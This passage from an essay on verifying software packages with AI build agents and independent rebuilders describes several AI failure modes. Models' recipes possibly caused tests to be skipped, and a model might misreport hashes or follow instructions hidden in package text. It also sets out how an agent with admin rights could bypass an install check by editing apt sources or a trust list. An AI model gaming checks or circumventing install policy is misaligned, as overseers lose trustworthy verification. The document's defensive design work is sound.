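A verifier should also take the expected commit or archive hash from the publisher's claim. When Vibenix, an agent that writes Nix recipes, doesn't have the hash of a download beforehand, it enters a dummy value, lets the build fail, and copies the actual hash from Nix's error message, as human packagers do. The recipe then records the hash of whatever the server sent the first time. If someone had already moved the photo viewer's tag to a malicious commit, the recipe would record the hash of the malicious source.

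Requiring a recipe to declare every input doesn't stop it from copying the release. The recipe could declare the release itself as an input, with the correct hash, then unpack it and present it as the result. Nix would allow this. The checker therefore has to compare the inputs with the release and the files inside it, and reject any that match. This restriction applies only to the final build. An agent may study the release while searching for a recipe, as long as the final build runs on a fresh machine that doesn't contain the release. For example, oss-rebuild derives its build instructions partly by analysing the published package (pkg.go.dev, *OSS Rebuild*, 2024).

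Even then, the recipe can contain bytes from the release, as the Bitcoin recipe seems to. A short recipe can't hold a whole program, but it can easily hold one altered instruction. A fixed rule can reject recipes that edit the finished file, and a person can read the recipes that pass.

Rules that limit what a model may change are practical. *RELAY* (Nourry and Higo, 2026) describes a system in which a model repairs old builds but may change only the build environment, such as build scripts, download addresses and compiler versions. The system checks each repair before running it and rejects any that changes the program's source. Without a rule like this, a repair can change the claimed source. *EvidenT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined failed Linux packages and their later successful builds, and found that 28% of the successful repairs had required changes to the source archive.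 Those repairs may have been good, but a binary built from modified source can't confirm that the published binary came from the original source.

Another easy test is to run the same recipe on the next release, changing only the source and its declared hash. Replacement bytes that reflect how the toolchain works may still be right, but a checksum copied from version 31.0 will probably be wrong. A byte that hides an intruder's change will probably be wrong too if the surrounding code has moved.

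### How well agents build and repair packages

Agents are already useful for this search. Monis and colleagues gave Vibenix 466 pieces of software to package. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, Vibenix produced a recipe that built for 95.3% of them, at an average cost of 14 cents. A tool that prompted the same model only once, without showing it the build errors, succeeded for 5.6%. Vibenix was also used to update and repair 267 existing packages, and it got 87.6% of them to build.

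A successful build is a weak test of whether a package works. The researchers examined 100 of the packages by hand and found only 47% worked properly. They then had the model run each package in a virtual machine and improve the recipe, which raised the share to 82%.

Automatic tests did not show this improvement. Of the packages they covered, 86% passed before the extra step and 85% passed after it. Monis and colleagues suspect that some recipes caused Nix to skip tests, for example by describing a Python library as an application. If so, the model was influencing whether the check ran. A verifier can avoid this by keeping its tests out of the recipe and treating a skipped test as a failure.

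Feedback also helped on Build-bench, the test of packages that compile on one type of processor but not another. Zhao and colleagues report that when packages were moved from ordinary PC processors to ARM, GPT-5 repaired only 6.13% of them in a single attempt without tools. With tools, and with the new build log each time, it had repaired 36.81% after one round and 63.19%, its best result, after three. In the other direction, it repaired 29.52% when it rewrote whole files and 40% when it wrote small patches.

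One Build-bench repair shows why a verifier needs a stricter test. The texmath package failed to build because its compiler didn't recognize a setting meant to make the output the same every time. GPT-5 removed the setting, and the package built after some further changes. The repair was reasonable, and it counted as a success because the benchmark only required the build to finish. A verifier would still have had to compare the result with the published file.

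EvidenT, which several of the same researchers built, repaired 118 of 219 packages that had failed on RISC-V, a newer processor design. A model that worked directly from the logs repaired four. Current models would probably do better than the older ones used in these studies. None of the studies required the rebuilt package to match a published one, whereas the Bitcoin agent's build had to.

### The outside checks

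Hashing is the simplest check to keep outside the model, which can misreport a hash. The installer should hash the exact file it is about to install. If the model chooses which file to hash, it can choose a clean copy instead, by mistake or by following instructions in the package's text.

Checking signatures and log entries requires exact arithmetic, which a verification program does quickly. A provenance record also contains text, such as workflow and branch names, and an attacker can choose some of it. A model might read "release-approved-by-security" as a reason for confidence, while the program only tests whether the field equals the expected value.

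That value has to come from a list that somebody made before the package arrived. A model that judges whether a repository looks official can be fooled, because an attacker can copy a project's logo, description and documentation. Relying on repository names caused a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, so the list should contain permanent identifiers where they exist. A model can suggest an entry, but a person should confirm it through another channel.

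The rebuild should run outside the model because files accumulate on the auditor's machine. The model has unpacked the publisher's archive there and perhaps run the publisher's program, so an old file can end up in the result, as in the example of the ready-made viewer in the out folder. A separate service should start a fresh machine, fetch the declared inputs, run the reviewed recipe and hash the output. It also needs a definition of "the same environment" that nobody can change after a failure. Debian's *Reproducible builds* provides one for Debian by listing what may differ between the original build machine and a rebuilder, including the clock, processor model, amount of memory, kernel version and order of files on disk.

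#### Agreement among rebuilders

One rebuilder can be dishonest or compromised, so a user may want several to agree. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, November 2025) announced a tool that enforces this on Debian. It works with apt, the program that downloads and installs Debian's packages. The user chooses which rebuilders to trust and how many of them must have reproduced a package. Before apt can install the package, repro-threshold requests signed statements from those rebuilders that they reproduced it. If too few have done so, the installation fails. Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration with two rebuilders in which every dependency of the requested package also had to pass.

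The user sets the policy beforehand, the rebuilders supply the evidence, and a short program counts the confirmations, all without a language model.

The choice of X and N matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given rebuilder, each rebuilder is offline 5% of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Rule | Rebuilders needed to approve a fake | Chance that the attacker has them | Chance that enough rebuilders are online |
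|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | about 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

Adding rebuilders without raising the threshold makes an attack easier, because the attacker has more targets to choose from. Three of five is better than two of two in both respects. The calculation leaves out anything the rebuilders share, such as a compiler.

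docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0* calls the tool "very experimental" and is frank about its limits. Rebuilders can see which packages a user is interested in. Some packages, including the Linux kernel when kpcyrd announced the tool, can't yet be reproduced, so users can put them on a list of packages to "blindly trust". An attacker would naturally prefer to alter a package on that list.

Organizations can apply the same idea to their own releases. In an abstract that Reproducible Builds reprints, Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz describe how the security project DevGuard builds its container images on GitHub and again on government-hosted GitLab servers, then compares the hashes. They argue that this protects against tampering better than provenance alone.

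#### Keys and permission to install

If an auditor model can read the key that signs rebuild results, anyone who gains control of the model can sign a false result. TanStack's attacker similarly ran code inside the release workflow and took its identity token. The key should belong to a separate service that signs a statement only when its own comparison succeeds. The service should not accept the statement's text from the model.

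A program that the model can't reconfigure must decide whether to install the package. Repro-threshold takes effect because the addresses in apt's list of package sources begin with "reproduced+https". An agent with administrator rights could bypass the check by deleting "reproduced+" or adding the package to the "blindly trust" list. It might do this without bad intentions if it was told to get a program working and took the failed check for another build error. The agent should therefore run under an account that can request an installation but can't change the policy or install anything directly.

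### Work for the model

Within these limits, the model can still do most of the skilled work. It can find the commit, write the build recipe and repair the recipe when a dependency disappears, because the rebuild will show whether the model succeeded. When the bytes differ, it can propose a cause that a program can test.

A language model can also rank differences, so that a reviewer with little time starts with a new script that runs during the build rather than a changed copyright year. No program can confirm that the ranking is right. A poor ranking does limited damage if the installer still refuses every package with an unexplained difference, but it becomes dangerous when reviewers read only the top ten differences and approve the rest.

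Source review is the hardest case, because no fixed program can decide whether source code is malicious. A model's opinion is useful there and will often be the only one available. If the model finds a problem, it can give the file and line for a person to check. If it finds nothing, all the outside checks should still be run.

### Five attacks against the checks

The table shows which checks would probably have raised an alarm in five of the attacks described earlier. Nobody ran all of these checks at the time, so the entries are reconstructions.

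| Attack | Hash, signature and log | Expected builder | Isolated rebuild | Source review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No | No | Yes | No |
| xz | No | No | Only from the repository | Perhaps, if it included the release archive |
| TanStack | No | No | Very probably | No |
| GHAPPIER | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Thompson's compiler | No | No | Only with an unrelated compiler | No |

The first two checks are still useful, despite the "No" answers in their columns. In these five cases the attackers got into the genuine process or corrupted something it relied on. If an outsider simply replaced a published file, as Codecov's attackers did, the replacement would fail both checks.

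Rebuilding the source in an isolated environment and comparing the result with the shipped binary works best. To detect the xz backdoor, the rebuild must start from the repository source instead of the release tarball, and to detect Thompson's compiler attack, it must start from a compiler without the backdoor. SolarWinds would have needed to make its build reproducible first, because otherwise the malicious change could have been hard to spot among harmless differences.

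Custody of signing keys, which the table leaves out, would have mattered only against TanStack's attacker.

A threshold also imposes a delay, because users can't install a new package until enough rebuilders have finished. That delay might have helped even against GHAPPIER, where the rebuilders would have confirmed the malicious package. The package was the latest version for only about 35 minutes, so if the rebuilds had taken an hour, users with such a rule would have avoided it. The same rule would also delay urgent security fixes.

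GHAPPIER is the only one of the five attacks whose outcome depended entirely on someone judging the source correctly. A fixed program can require a second person to approve each change, but it can't make that person read it carefully.

### When a model writes the checker

Models now write much of new software, including the kind of program that would do this checking. One could object that the fixed program is no longer separate from the model, since trusting the checker means trusting the model that wrote it.

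But in that case the operator asks the model to write a program once, rather than to judge each package. People can review and test the program before anyone relies on it, as they can with daleq4py's rules.

Relay, the system for repairing old builds, uses an ordinary program to check a model's repairs. Nourry and Higo started with 14,159 historical builds from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs for crashes, and found that 69.7% could no longer be rebuilt and verified. Many had failed for the same few reasons, such as a download address that no longer existed. Relay has the model study typical failures and write a repair rule. The program checks that the rule stays within its permitted scope, applies it and rebuilds the affected software. If the rebuild succeeds, or at least gets past the original error, Relay keeps the rule and applies it to later cases without calling the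 model again.

One such rule reads the name of a missing Rust toolchain from the error message and installs that toolchain, which helped recover 22 cases across seven projects. In two weeks without human help, the system's rules contributed to 238 restored builds, compared with 231 in three months when a researcher guided the model. Agents that worked on each case separately restored about as many builds as the rules did, but needed 2.3 to 3.6 times as many build runs per success.

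The evidence applies only partly to checkers. A bad repair rule usually makes the build fail, but a bad checking rule may accept an altered package without any visible error. Testing a checker therefore requires packages known to be bad. A tester can take a good package and change one byte, replace the repository's name with a similar one, or remove one rebuilder's confirmation. The checker should reject every version, since the tester deliberately made each one bad. A model can help produce thousands of them.

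Such tests will find careless mistakes but not a deliberate exception for one file, like the one for the login program in Thompson's compiler. To find that, someone has to read the checker, so it should be short. An operator can also require that two checkers by different authors accept each package, or demand a machine-checked proof for the most important parts. Models don't need to write all of this from scratch, since programs that compute SHA-256 and verify signatures were in wide use long before language models could code.

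Human-written checkers have faults too. Version 0.1.2 of repro-threshold, released in May, addresses a published security advisory (Debian, 2026). Somebody has to install such updates, but an agent allowed to install them could replace the checker with one that accepts everything. The installed version should therefore accept an update only if enough rebuilders have confirmed it, as with any other package.
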